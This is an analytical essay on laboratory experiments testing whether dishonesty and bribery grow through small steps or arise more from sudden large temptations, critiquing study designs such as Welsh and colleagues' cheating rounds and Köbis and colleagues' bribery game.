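# Small steps toward wrongdoing: experiments on gradual dishonesty and the normalization of deviance

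## The slippery-slope claim and how it is tested

The slippery-slope claim is that people are more likely to commit serious wrongdoing, or to tolerate it, when it develops in small steps than when it happens all at once. Business ethics teachers repeat the claim, convicted fraudsters describe their own crimes this way, and psychologists and economists have been trying to test it in the laboratory since the late 2000s. The claim describes a tendency, whereas the slippery-slope fallacy treats each step toward disaster as certain once someone has taken the one before. Ou, Sun and colleagues (2019) warn against this fallacy in their review of the research, *Do Not Commit Evil Even if It is Small*.

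Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, give the example of an accountant who audits a large client that pays the accounting firm tens of millions of dollars a year. In one version, the client's statements are clean for three years, and in the fourth the client stretches the law and in places breaks it. In the other version, only the first year is clean. The client stretches the law a little in the second year, perhaps violates accounting standards in the third, and by the fourth behaves exactly as badly as in the first version. Gino and Bazerman expected the accountant to be much less likely to refuse to sign the fourth-year statements after the gradual decline.

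People who have seen fraud from the inside often describe it as gradual. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes Cynthia Cooper, who exposed the accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom, as saying that people lose their ethical footing "one step at a time". Such testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show how many people faced each kind of temptation. Suppose 900 employees face temptations that grow slowly, and 10 percent of them commit serious fraud, while 100 employees face a large temptation without warning, and 20 percent of them do. Ninety of the 110 fraudsters can then truthfully say they started small, even though sudden temptation led to fraud at twice the rate.

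### Five questions under one name

The slippery-slope claim, as usually stated, combines at least five questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

People may cheat more when temptation rises by degrees. A clerk who could pocket $1, then $10, then $100 may take the $100 more often than a clerk whose first opportunity is $100. Repetition alone may also be enough, so that the fiftieth padded expense claim is larger than the first although the rules and rewards never changed, a pattern called escalation with repetition. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) use this distinction to separate earlier studies. David Welsh and colleagues (2015) raised the payoff for cheating from round to round, whereas Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) gave people a long series of opportunities with no upward trend in payoff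 and tested whether their dishonesty grew.

The auditor, by contrast, commits none of the client's misconduct and only has to notice it and object. Someone who agrees to another person's requests is in a different position, because the requester chooses the steps and the person agreeing may feel bound by the first yes. Salespeople and fundraisers have long used the foot-in-the-door technique, getting agreement to a small request first to make agreement to a larger one more likely. Hartson and Sherman (2012) suggest that gradual escalation draws people into immoral acts partly through such early commitments, and partly by making the acts look like points on a continuum with no boundary between them.

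The fifth question is about organizations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept as normal what its own standards once counted as a warning or a breach. Her case was the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The people at the end of such a drift may not be the people who began it, because a new engineer or bookkeeper learns the current practice as the ordinary one and never takes the small steps that led to it. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to drift, so the evidence comes from records and case histories.

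### The comparison

For individuals, experimenters can run a clean test. Let *F* be the final act, say taking $100 that belongs to someone else. The experimenter assigns people at random to one of two schedules of temptation, each *n* rounds long, which end at the same size *s*:

- gradual condition: *s*₁ < *s*₂ < … < *s*ₙ = *s*
- abrupt condition: nothing, or some harmless level, until round *n*, and then *s*

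The effect is the difference between two probabilities:

Δ = P(*F* | gradual) − P(*F* | abrupt)

A positive Δ supports the slippery-slope claim. A negative Δ means that people do the serious wrong more often when the chance comes suddenly than when a minor wrong comes first. Nils Köbis and colleagues found this pattern in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* and described it as a steep cliff. When the experimenter records how much people steal or overstate, Δ uses average amounts instead of probabilities.

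If 40 of 100 people in the gradual condition commit the act and 25 of 100 in the abrupt condition do, Δ is 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.28. Many experiments in this field are smaller. With 38 people in each condition, as in Gino and Bazerman's first study, the same proportions give an interval from about −0.06 to 0.36, which includes no effect and even a small effect in the steep-cliff direction.

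Testing the claim requires both a gradual and an abrupt condition. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of rising strength. Bazerman and Gino (2012), in *Behavioral Ethics*, report that over 60 percent went to the highest voltage. Ou and colleagues cite the small increments as one likely reason for that figure, and guess that more people would have refused a sudden jump to the highest voltage. But the procedure as they describe it has no abrupt condition, so it gives P(*F* | gradual) without the P(*F* | abrupt) needed for comparison.

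The result also depends on who is counted. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in the gradual condition take the small step and 30 of those 50 go on to the large one, while 40 of 100 people in the abrupt condition take the large one directly. Among those who took the small step, the rate is 60 percent, which seems to support the slippery-slope claim. Among everyone in the gradual condition, it is 30 percent, and Δ is −0.10. The comparison should include everyone, because people who accept a small bribe were probably more willing to take bribes to begin with.

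Then there is the matter of what the two schedules share. They should have the same final stakes, the same total pay and the same number of opportunities, and few designs manage all of these. The Association for Psychological Science, in *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, describes an experiment in which Welsh and colleagues paid 73 students for solving math problems under three schedules:

| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Pay for one correct answer in each round |
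|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | $0.25 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $3.75 |
| Abrupt | $0 | $0 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Constant | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |

The abrupt and gradual conditions have the same final stakes but differ in total pay and in the number of rounds in which a lie earns money. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Students in the abrupt condition have worked two rounds for nothing and may feel that the experimenter owes them something, which would increase their cheating and hide a slippery-slope effect. The gradual condition gives students two paid rounds to learn that lying brings no penalty, which would also increase cheating and could be mistaken for a slippery-slope effect. The constant condition helps with this second problem because it offers the same number of paid chances to cheat without raising the stakes.

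Köbis and colleagues came closer to equating the gradual and abrupt routes in their bribery game. Players competed for a public contract and could bribe the official with a lavish trip, either immediately or after a smaller bribe of a banquet invitation. The two routes cost the same overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. No design can make the routes fully equal, because a series of small wrongs contains more wrongs than a single large one.

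Whether dishonesty grows over repeated rounds can depend on how participants are paid. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had 76 students report die rolls over 20 rounds. When one randomly chosen round determined the pay, lying rose across the rounds. When every round counted, it rose and then fell, perhaps because people felt they had earned enough. Only 38 students were tested under each rule, so the exact curves deserve little weight. However, *Cognitive load promotes honesty* offers the same difference in payment as a possible reason why dishonesty tended to decline in one of its experiments but grew in the study by Garrett and colleagues.

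### The laboratory tasks

Most of the experiments use one of a few tasks, all of which let people earn money by misreporting something.

In the private die roll, participants roll where nobody can see and report the number, and higher numbers pay more. If 120 people roll once, about 20 should get a six. If 40 report one, chance is very unlikely to explain the excess (the standard deviation is about 4), and roughly 20 of the 100 who rolled lower have lied. No one can tell which 20, since any single six may be real. In small groups, even the number of liars is hard to estimate, because honest rolls can be uneven. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) includes a simulation of honest rolling in which 100 rolls departed from a perfectly even distribution by 18 percent on average. The researchers also filmed 101 participants, with their knowledge, so they could check each report: 27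 claimed a better roll than they had, 6 claimed a worse one, 59 told the truth and 9 never rolled.

Experimenters can also get data on individual participants by deceiving them. Wu and colleagues let students click for a throw as often as they liked but asked them to write down the first result by hand, claiming that a fault made the program save only the last one. In fact, the experimenters could check every entry against the program's record. The method depends on participants believing the story, and suspicious ones may behave more honestly than they otherwise would.

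Self-scored matrix puzzles test honesty about performance rather than luck. Each puzzle is a grid of numbers, two of which add up to exactly ten, such as 4.81 and 5.19. In the basic version Bazerman and Gino describe, participants get four or five minutes for 20 puzzles and earn perhaps 50 cents for each one they solve. An experimenter checks one group's work, while the other group reports its own scores and shreds its worksheets. If the checked group averages 7 and the shredder group 11, the second group has overclaimed by about four puzzles, or $2, per person. The averages don't show whether everyone added four or a third of the group added twelve. Welsh and colleagues printed matching codes on worksheets and answer sheets so they could compare each student's claim with the work actually done.

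In one of the two forms of the coin-jar task, Gino and Bazerman had participants act as auditors. Participants saw a picture of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, along with another person's estimate, and could sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was accurate within 10 percent. Signing earned them 4 percent of the estimate, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate paid 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents. In the abrupt condition, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. In the gradual condition, they rose by 40 cents a round, and the two conditions were identical from round 11 to round 16. Researchers can tell who signed each statement, but a participant who signed may have misjudged the jar in good faith. The gradual condition also had more bad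 estimates, because its estimates passed the 10 percent limit in round 4, giving it thirteen such rounds instead of six. A later replication using the same procedure failed to reproduce the result.

In the other form, the participant is an adviser who sees the jar clearly and tells a partner with a blurred picture how much money it holds. The experimenter can set the pay so that the adviser gains and the partner loses when the adviser overstates the amount. If an adviser would say $15 when paid for accuracy but says $20 when paid for exaggeration, the $5 difference measures that person's dishonesty. Because the measure is in dollars, researchers can use the task to track whether dishonesty grows over many rounds.

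This is related to the sender-receiver game, in which one player knows the payoffs and sends the other a message about them. Suppose option A gives the sender $5 and the receiver $6, and option B gives the sender $6 and the receiver $5. A sender who writes that B is better for the receiver has lied to gain one dollar, and the experimenter knows who lied. The measure can only undercount deception, because a sender who expects disbelief can mislead by telling the truth.

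Reeck and Ariely use a quicker task for very long series. Participants see 20 dots for one second and say whether more lie to the left or the right of a line. "Left" pays half a cent and "right" pays five cents, regardless of which answer is correct. Participants first do an unpaid round, which measures how often they make mistakes. In a pilot with 36 students, participants answered "right" when more dots were on the left 9 percent of the time without pay and 51 percent with pay.

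Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so group totals are enough to estimate Δ. Testing for escalation with repetition requires individual records. If a group's average claim rises from 7 puzzles to 9 to 11, group totals can't show whether the same few people are telling bigger lies or previously honest people are starting to tell small ones.

### Why small steps might corrupt, and why they might not

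*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) lists the slippery slope among the things that help people hide the ethical side of a decision from themselves. Gino and Bazerman take from it the "induction mechanism", by which people judge a new act against past ones and accept it if it differs only slightly from the last acceptable act. For example, someone who accepts any increase of up to 40 cents will go from $10 to $14 in ten steps but object to a single increase of $4. On this account, whether wrongdoers or observers object depends on the largest single step rather than the total change, and a reminder of the starting point should weaken the effect of gradual change. Gino and Bazerman add that observers may fail to notice slow change at all, as viewers miss gradual changes in a picture. This is a separate prediction, because people can notice a small decline and still judge it acceptable.

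Moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, means justifying an act to oneself so that it no longer conflicts with one's standards, for example by spreading the responsibility or redescribing the act as harmless. A small wrong is easy to excuse, and the same excuse can then be used for a larger one. If this drives the effect, people in the gradual condition should hold stronger justifications just before the final temptation, and those justifications should account for their extra cheating. Welsh and colleagues measured justifications at that point and reported this pattern. But a questionnaire cannot show whether the excuses cause the cheating or merely accompany a growing willingness to cheat. Testing that would require an experiment that manipulates the excuses.

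A third account starts from people's wish to keep a good self-image. *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice* (Ayal, Hochman and Ariely, 2016) notes that most people cheat, but usually far less than they could. It attributes this to "ethical dissonance", the tension between wanting the gain and wanting to think well of oneself. On its own, this account predicts a limit on cheating, not a gradual increase. It predicts an increase only if a small lie raises the limit for later ones. The account can also explain the opposite result. *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article co-written by two of the bribery researchers, suggests that people may find a single large wrong easier to excuse as a one-time thing than a series of smaller ones. Because the account fits either result, an experiment that finds one of them gives it little support.

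Emotional adaptation makes a more specific prediction. Adaptation means that a response weakens as a stimulus is repeated, and here the response is discomfort at one's own lying. As that discomfort fades, dishonesty should grow even if the temptation doesn't, but only in people who have lied, because someone who has resisted every small temptation has had nothing to get used to. Garrett and colleagues looked for the fading response in brain scans. Reeck and Ariely read that work as consistent with Bandura's idea that self-reproach weakens with practice. Their reading shows how hard it is to tell these accounts apart by behavior alone, because dulled feelings and well-rehearsed excuses both lead to increasing dishonesty.

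Other theories predict that wrongdoing makes further wrongdoing less likely. Bazerman and Gino summarize the psychologist Mordecai Nisan's moral balance model, in which people keep a running account of their recent conduct. Good deeds raise the balance, bad ones lower it, and people avoid letting it drop below a personal minimum. Someone who has just offered a small bribe has less credit left for a large one, so Δ should be negative, and over many rounds lapses should alternate with restraint. Psychologists call restoring the balance moral cleansing, and *Why Does the “Sinner” Act Prosocially?* describes it as worthy actions that cancel out an earlier violation. The model also allows for moral licensing, in which a good deed makes a later bad one easier.

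The evidence for licensing depends heavily on whether anyone is watching. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to favor positive results, they found a moderate effect when others observed the participants (0.51 standard deviations) and no effect when nobody did (−0.01). The good deed came first in those experiments, so they do not directly test restraint after a lapse. If restraint also depends on an audience, moral balance should have little effect in a private die roll and more in an office where colleagues saw the first offense.

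## Experiments in which temptation rises step by step

The main laboratory evidence for the slippery-slope claim comes from *The Slippery Slope* (2015), in which David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez, Deirdre Snyder and Michael Christian reported four experiments. All four ran over several rounds, and together they used three different tasks, according to *The slippery slope is all downhill*, an article from Christian's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler. In the experiment with 73 students, pay per correct answer rose from $0.25 to $2.50 in the gradual condition, and the last-round rate was $2.50 in all three conditions. After each round, the students received an answer sheet, marked their own work and took their earnings in cash from an envelope.

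Students in the gradual condition cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions, the Association for Psychological Science reports. *How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* (Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, 2014) gives percentages for two of the three schedules. In the gradual condition, 50 percent of participants cheated in the first round and 60 percent in the last, compared with about 30 percent in the last round of the abrupt condition. The difference between the last-round rates, Δ, is therefore about 0.30, and the gradual rate is about twice the abrupt one. The article gives no rate for the constant condition, so its figures can't confirm the doubling for that comparison.

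If these percentages come from the 73-student experiment, whose pay rates they match, each condition had about 24 students, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Δ runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.57, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Welsh and colleagues report support for their account in all four experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be if we had only this interval. But the result doesn't hold for every kind of wrongdoing, since the experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the reverse.

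Cheating also didn't escalate much. Half of the participants in the gradual condition cheated in the first round, before any build-up, and the share grew by only ten percentage points while the stakes grew tenfold. Mostly, the money grew. A student who adds two problems to the true score in every round takes an unearned $0.50 in the first, $2 in the second and $5 in the third, without exaggerating the score any more than before.

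More people cheated for a quarter at the first opportunity than for $2.50 after two unpaid rounds. Welsh and colleagues attribute this to small wrongs being easier to justify than large ones. On this reading, low stakes lead some people to cheat who would have refused a large first temptation, and most of them then keep cheating. If about 30 percent of any group would cheat for $2.50 without smaller temptations first, the gradual increase accounts for the other 30 percent who did so in the gradual condition.

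### What else differs between the schedules

Students in the gradual condition cheated more than students in the abrupt condition, possibly only because they had two paid rounds to learn that nobody checked.

Fatigue is another possible cause of the slippery slope. Ou and colleagues include it on the theory that people have a limited supply of self-control, which they deplete each time they resist a temptation. A student who has twice struggled with the temptation of the envelope may have less self-control left for the third round than one who has spent two rounds solving problems without pay.

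Learning and fatigue should affect students in the constant condition just as much. If those students cheated only half as often in the last round, as the Association for Psychological Science's summary implies, neither learning nor fatigue is enough of an explanation by itself.

But the constant condition also differs in how much money the students already had. If every student claims seven correct answers a round, then by the start of the last round a student in the constant condition has taken $35, one in the gradual condition $8.75, and one in the abrupt condition nothing. People who feel well paid may see less reason to cheat.

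Wu and colleagues tested this possibility in two further experiments with their 20-round die-rolling task, paying students for every round. In one, half of the 130 students received a basic payment of 8 yuan on top of their winnings. They lied 1.5 times on average, compared with 3.4 times for students who received no basic payment. In the other, 128 students first named the pay they would consider ideal, and the experimenters gave them either 10 or 60 percent of it as a basic payment. Students who received 10 percent lied 3.9 times on average, and those who received 60 percent lied 1.1 times.

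In the fitted curves, lying increased over the rounds in the poorly paid groups, but rose and then fell in the well-paid ones. The evidence for this difference in growth is weaker than the evidence for the difference in total lies. On the main statistical test, the two groups' changes from round to round did not differ significantly in the 130-student experiment (p = 0.49), but did in the other. Wu and colleagues had the students in the first experiment add up their earnings every five rounds, and suspect that this reminder encouraged lying.

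The candidate explanations predict different patterns in Welsh and colleagues' last round:

| If the cause is | Cheating in gradual compared with abrupt | Cheating in gradual compared with constant |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes that rise in steps | More | More |
| Learning that nobody checks | More | The same |
| Worn-down self-control | More | The same |
| Feeling underpaid | Less | More |

Students in the gradual condition reportedly cheated more than students in either the abrupt or the constant condition. Only rising stakes would predict both differences alone, but learning and underpayment together could also produce them. Students in the gradual condition would cheat more than the abrupt group because they had learned that nobody checks, and more than the constant group because they had earned less. The effect of learning would have to outweigh the abrupt group's annoyance at two rounds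 without pay.

An experimenter could determine whether the steady rise in temptation matters by adding a fourth schedule that pays $1.00, then $0.25, then $2.50. This schedule would match the gradual one in total pay, number of chances to cheat and final stakes, but the temptation wouldn't rise steadily. If cheating in the last round were just as common, the steady rise would have had no effect.

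Another approach is to keep pay constant and make the work harder. Ou and colleagues describe a mental arithmetic task in which the answer appears on the screen after a few seconds unless the participant presses the space bar, and the computer records who lets it appear. The problems either get harder each round or stay easy until the last round. This removes the difference in pay rates, but participants in the gradual condition face more hard problems and may reach the last round more tired or frustrated.

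### Whether excuses cause the later cheating

Welsh and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether the gradual schedule increases cheating through moral disengagement, measured by how strongly participants justify cheating. The analysis splits the schedule's effect on cheating into a part that runs through justification and a part that does not. If the schedule raises the justification score by *a* points, and each additional point goes with *b* more cheating among people on the same schedule, the part that runs through justification is *a* × *b*.

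Random assignment makes *a* trustworthy because the groups start out alike, but it does not do the same for *b*, which compares people whose excuses differ for reasons the experimenter did not control. Mulder and van Dijk (2020) raise this objection against Welsh and colleagues in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*. The participants who were inclined to cheat more and more may also have been inclined to make excuses.

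A small model shows how far wrong the analysis can go. Let *X* be 1 in the gradual condition and 0 in the abrupt condition, and let *U* be a student's general laxity about money, which raises both excuses and cheating:

excuses = *aX* + *U*

cheating = *cX* + *U*

In this model excuses have no effect on cheating at all. But since *U* equals excuses minus *aX*, the second line can also take the form

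cheating = (*c* − *a*)*X* + excuses

A researcher who predicts cheating from both the schedule and the excuses will therefore find *b* = 1 and conclude that the schedule has an effect of size *a* on cheating through excuses. If *a* equals *c*, excuses will seem to explain the schedule's whole effect.

The timing of the questions about justification is also a problem. Participants in the gradual condition answered them after two rounds in which many had cheated, while those in the abrupt condition had had no reason to cheat and so had nothing to excuse. If people cheat first and make excuses afterward, scores would be higher in the gradual condition even if the excuses had no effect on later behavior.

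Mulder and van Dijk got around this in three experiments by giving people the excuses and seeing what they did next. They also measured moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's sense of self, by asking participants how much it mattered to them to be honest, fair, kind and so on.

In the first experiment, 373 people imagined a business dinner in China at which four diners split a €40 bill. Some imagined claiming their own €10 back from the company, and others the full €40. Each then wrote a plea arguing that claiming the whole bill was or was not acceptable. Finally, they read about a similar dinner in Jordan and rated, from 1 to 7, how inclined they would be to claim the full amount.

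Those who had argued that it was acceptable scored about 1.1 points higher, whether they had imagined an honest or a dishonest first claim. The excuses therefore seem to have encouraged overclaiming in general, rather than specifically making one dishonest claim lead to another. After a dishonest first claim, writing excuses raised the rating by about 1.5 points among people low in moral identity and by about 0.8 among those high in it, but only the first increase was statistically significant. After an honest claim, the effect was unexpectedly larger in the high group. The test for this whole pattern fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

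The second experiment gave a clearer result. About a month after filling in the moral identity questionnaire, 150 psychology students imagined a supermarket cashier handing them €5 too much. They imagined keeping or returning it, wrote arguments for or against keeping it, and then said what they would do if a greengrocer gave them €10 too much. Among students with low moral identity scores who had imagined keeping the €5, writing arguments for keeping it raised the tendency to keep the €10 by about one point on a four-point scale. It had no effect on students with high scores or on those who had imagined returning the money.

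In both experiments, people said what they would do in imagined situations, and the experimenters chose the first wrong act for them. The third experiment involved real lies. Mulder and van Dijk showed 109 business students ten ways of dividing €50 with a partner, who could not see the amounts. Each student then sent the partner a message saying which option would pay the partner most. The honest message gave the partner everything, and each of the other nine moved more of the money to the sender. The students then wrote their excuses or objections and sent another message to a new partner. The experimenters paid out one randomly selected decision.

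In the first round, 85 percent of the students lied. The most common lie, told by 40 percent, led to a nearly equal split slightly in the liar's favor, and only 10 percent tried to take everything. Dishonesty did not generally increase in the second round. Everyone who had been honest stayed honest, the honest share rose from 15 to 19 percent, and 68 percent of those who had lied sent exactly the same message again. Mulder and van Dijk count repeating a lie of the same size as a form of escalation, but in the ordinary sense of the word, most of these students did not escalate.

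Writing excuses made no difference to the liars as a whole, but its effect depended on moral identity (p = 0.04). Liars with low moral identity tended to tell bigger lies after writing excuses than after writing objections, while those with high moral identity did not. The effect in the low-identity group was not quite significant on its own (p = 0.07), and it is the only effect in the three experiments that concerns actual behavior.

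Mulder and van Dijk had no group that wrote nothing, so the differences between excuse writers and objection writers could arise because writing objections restrains people, while writing excuses might have no effect. Participants who had just argued for keeping the money may also have wanted to sound consistent when answering the next question. The second experiment, but not the other two, supported the proposed explanation for the split by moral identity, which is that people with high moral identity don't believe their own excuses and keep feeling guilty. The results make it plausible that excuses contribute to further wrongdoing in some people. The experiments didn't test whether small steps produce those excuses, because none of the three compared a gradual condition with an abrupt one.

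In one experiment, Welsh and colleagues had participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat. This was meant to induce a "prevention focus", in which people concentrate on avoiding losses and mistakes, and it reduced the effect of the gradual schedule. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler, the added vigilance stops people from justifying their cheating. The exercise may also simply have reminded participants that they could get caught.

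A weaker effect of the schedule is also hard to interpret when the two conditions start from such different rates of cheating. Suppose that thinking about risk persuades half of the would-be cheaters in each condition to stay honest. Cheating then falls from 60 to 30 percent in the gradual condition and from 30 to 15 percent in the abrupt condition, and Δ shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15. The intervention would appear to have weakened the effect of gradual temptation, even though it had worked equally well in both conditions. An employer who wanted less cheating could still welcome this result, but a psychologist would learn little from it about why gradual temptation corrupts.

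### When single lapses turn into continuous cheating

Three rounds are too few to show a habit forming. Reeck and Ariely ran six experiments to test whether occasional cheating becomes continuous. In their dot task, answering "right" pays ten times as much as answering "left". An occasional cheater answers truthfully on most trials where "left" is correct and lies on a few. If that person shifts to continuous cheating, they answer "right" almost regardless of where the dots are.

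Reeck and Ariely report that gradual change made this transition more likely, as did rewards that served the participant's own interest. Being unfairly deprived of money also made it more likely, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that poorly paid students lied more. Drawing participants' attention to their self-interested choices made the transition less likely. They also report that moral disengagement mediated the effect of gradual change, but this claim is open to the same objection as Welsh and colleagues' unless the experimenters controlled the excuses.

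Welsh and colleagues' experiments use Δ to compare how many people commit a particular final act, while Reeck and Ariely look for a change in a person's pattern of behavior. They conclude that dishonest acts are not independent of one another and that earlier ones can contribute to later ones. This is a stronger claim than that people cheat a lot, though the two are easy to confuse.

If half the people in a group lie on 90 percent of their opportunities and the other half on 10 percent, and nobody ever changes, someone who has just lied has an 82 percent chance of lying next time, compared with 18 percent for someone who has just told the truth. The gap arises because a person who has just lied probably belongs to the half that lies often, not because one lie leads to another. To show that lying makes people lie more, a researcher has to find a change within individuals.

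Long runs of lies can mislead in a similar way. A person who lies at random on half of 100 opportunities has about a 4 percent chance of telling ten lies in a row at some point, and the chance rises to about 93 percent for someone who lies on 80 percent of them. Any condition that makes people lie more will therefore produce more runs that look like continuous cheating, even if no lie makes the next one likelier. Evidence of a transition is convincing only if a person's rate of lying clearly differs before and after it, preferably by an amount that chance variation around a steady rate would rarely produce.

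The finding about attention suggests what might keep a lapse from becoming a habit. Excuses and self-deception should work best when people aren't paying close attention to what they are doing. Paying attention also differs from Welsh and colleagues' intervention, since a person can notice a selfish choice without thinking about punishment. If attention helps because people notice their selfish choices, something other than fear of getting caught can interrupt the slide into dishonesty. An independent replication would be especially valuable, partly because evidence emerged that someone had fabricated some of the data in a 2012 paper Ariely co-wrote, and the journal retracted it.

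## Experiments in which a sudden large temptation corrupts more

In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), the psychologists Nils Köbis, Jan-Willem van Prooijen, Francesca Righetti and Paul Van Lange report four experiments that contradict the slippery-slope claim. All four used a game in which players could bribe a public official. In each experiment, players were more likely to give a large bribe when they could do so immediately than when a small bribe came first.

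### The bidding game

The player's construction company competes with one rival for a contract worth $120,000 in each of five rounds. Each side has $50,000 a round to bid with. The official gives the contract to the higher bidder, or splits it if the bids are equal. Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2015) set out the payoffs in *Who Doesn’t?* for an earlier version of the game, in which players keep whatever they don't bid. A player who bids $40,000 against a rival's $30,000 wins the contract and keeps $10,000, but the rival can then do better by bidding $50,000. The bidding settles only when both players bid everything, and each then earns $60,000 a round. An official who breaks ties in the player's favor doubles that to $120,000.

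The small bribe, a banquet, wins the player half of the tied rounds according to the Scientific American article, or a quarter according to the Association for Psychological Science. The large bribe, a private vacation, wins every tied round. Players in the abrupt condition can offer only the vacation, while those in the gradual condition can offer the banquet first and add the vacation later for the same total cost.

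In the first study, 86 students played against a computer program, which also played the official. The journalist Tom Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the odds of giving the large bribe were 4.82 times higher in the abrupt condition. If 20 percent of the gradual condition gave it, for example, that ratio implies 55 percent in the abrupt condition, which is less than three times the share, not 4.82 times. Δ would then be −0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.54 to −0.16 if the two conditions were equal in size.

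The other three studies changed the game to test whether the result held. One added a condition in which the second corrupt act was milder than the first, another paid players real money in proportion to their winnings, and the last used real people in all three roles and raised the stakes. The result was similar each time, which makes a chance finding unlikely. However, all four studies came from the same team, and no independent team appears to have published a direct replication, although the data and materials are public.

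In all four studies, players rated the large bribe as less moral than the small one or none at all. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports that neither these ratings nor the payoffs, which the experimenters kept constant, could explain the difference between the conditions.

The payoffs were the same for the two routes as a whole, but not for the last decision. If the banquet wins half of all ties, a player who has already given it expects $90,000 from a tied round, so the vacation adds only $30,000. In the abrupt condition, it adds $60,000. It also costs more there, because the player in the gradual condition has already paid part of the total. But if players would feel equally guilty about sending an official on vacation in both conditions, those in the gradual condition would feel that guilt for a smaller gain.

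### Who counts in the comparison

The gradual condition requires two decisions, and some people drop out at each. Suppose 100 people can give the large bribe at once, and 40 do. Another 100 can give the small bribe first. Sixty do, and 30 of those go on to give the large one.

The rate of large bribes in the gradual condition is then 30 percent of everyone, which makes Δ −0.10, but 50 percent of those who took the first step. Comparing that 50 percent with the 40 percent in the abrupt condition would be misleading, but a different benchmark can make it informative. If everyone who would give the large bribe at once would also give the small one, then about 40 of the 60 small bribers, or 67 percent, would have given the large bribe had the first step made no difference. Only 50 percent did, so giving the small bribe seems to have deterred some people from giving the large one. The gradual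 condition also increased the number of bribers from 40 to 60, which would matter to an anticorruption office that wants to prevent bribes of any size.

In one 2015 experiment, 66 students played the two-step version of the game. Of these, 42 gave the banquet, and 22 of those 42 went on to give the vacation. In another, 119 students could give only the vacation. Köbis and colleagues found no difference between the two experiments in how often students gave the vacation (p = 0.73). Their test statistics imply that they compared about 66 of the 119 students (55 percent) with 22 of the 42 who had given the banquet (52 percent).

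This comparison leaves out the 24 students who refused to give even the banquet. Including them lowers the rate in the two-step version to 33 percent and gives a Δ of about −0.22 (confidence interval −0.37 to −0.08). The experiment therefore shows either no effect or a considerable steep-cliff effect, depending on whether those students are counted.

These figures are much weaker evidence than a proper experiment would provide. The two groups were separate samples, the students in the two-step version had just answered questions about how common workplace misconduct is, and nobody could win real money. Köbis and colleagues made the comparison only to check whether those questions had encouraged bribery.

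In the two-step version, also, only students who gave the banquet got the chance to give the vacation. This restriction reduces the number of large bribes even if the small bribe has no psychological effect. If every player decided by tossing a coin, half of the players in the abrupt condition would give the vacation, compared with a quarter in the gradual condition, and the odds ratio would be 3. The restriction would also exclude players who are willing to pay for a vacation but think a banquet isn't worth the trouble.

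In the 2017 game, too, players in the gradual condition seem to have been able to give the vacation only if they had given the banquet, since the abstract describes people in that condition as having "previously engaged in minor forms of corruption". If so, some of the reported difference may come from players who were careless or indifferent. Experimenters could measure how much by offering everyone in the gradual condition the chance to give the vacation, including those who had refused to give the banquet.

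### Whether one large wrong is easier to excuse

Köbis and his co-authors attribute the steep cliff to people's wish to keep a good self-image. They suggest, in a passage quoted by Jacobs, that "a single severe act might be easier to justify than a two-step process", because each further corrupt act threatens that image again. Köbis told the Association for Psychological Science that this may apply especially when the decisions come in quick succession.

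One way to make the idea precise is to split the guilt over a bribe into a part that grows with the size of the bribe and a fixed part, *k*, for having bribed at all. Suppose the size-related guilt adds up to *g* on either route. The total guilt is then

abrupt: *g* + *k*

gradual: *g* + 2*k*

On this account, the abrupt route is easier on the conscience by *k*. Someone who believes in the slippery slope would reply that people incur the fixed part only once, because the excuse that worked for the banquet will also work for the vacation. They might add that the first bribe dulls the guilt over the second, so *g* is also smaller on the gradual route.

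The 2015 figures fit the idea of a new charge. Students were at least as willing to give the banquet (64 percent) as others were to give the vacation directly (55 percent). The large drop came afterward, when 20 of the 42 who had given the banquet stopped there. But they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to conscience. Some may have been satisfied with winning half of the ties, and others may have noticed that the vacation now added less.

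The moral ratings don't settle the question, because they measure how bad players thought the bribe was, not how bad they felt about themselves. A player can consider a vacation bribe equally wrong in both conditions and still feel worse about themselves when it is a second offense. The four studies also didn't vary the time between the two bribes, which would have tested Köbis's suggestion about quick succession.

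Two of the researchers acknowledge in Scientific American that the cause is still unknown. They also suggest that a golden opportunity may make people feel they are finally getting what they deserve. Fear of regret might also play a part. Reeck and Ariely describe a 2015 experiment by Effron and colleagues in which people cheated more when they believed it was their last chance, apparently because they didn't want to regret missing it. A player who sees only one way to beat the rival may similarly fear regretting a missed vacation.

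### Low bribes before high ones

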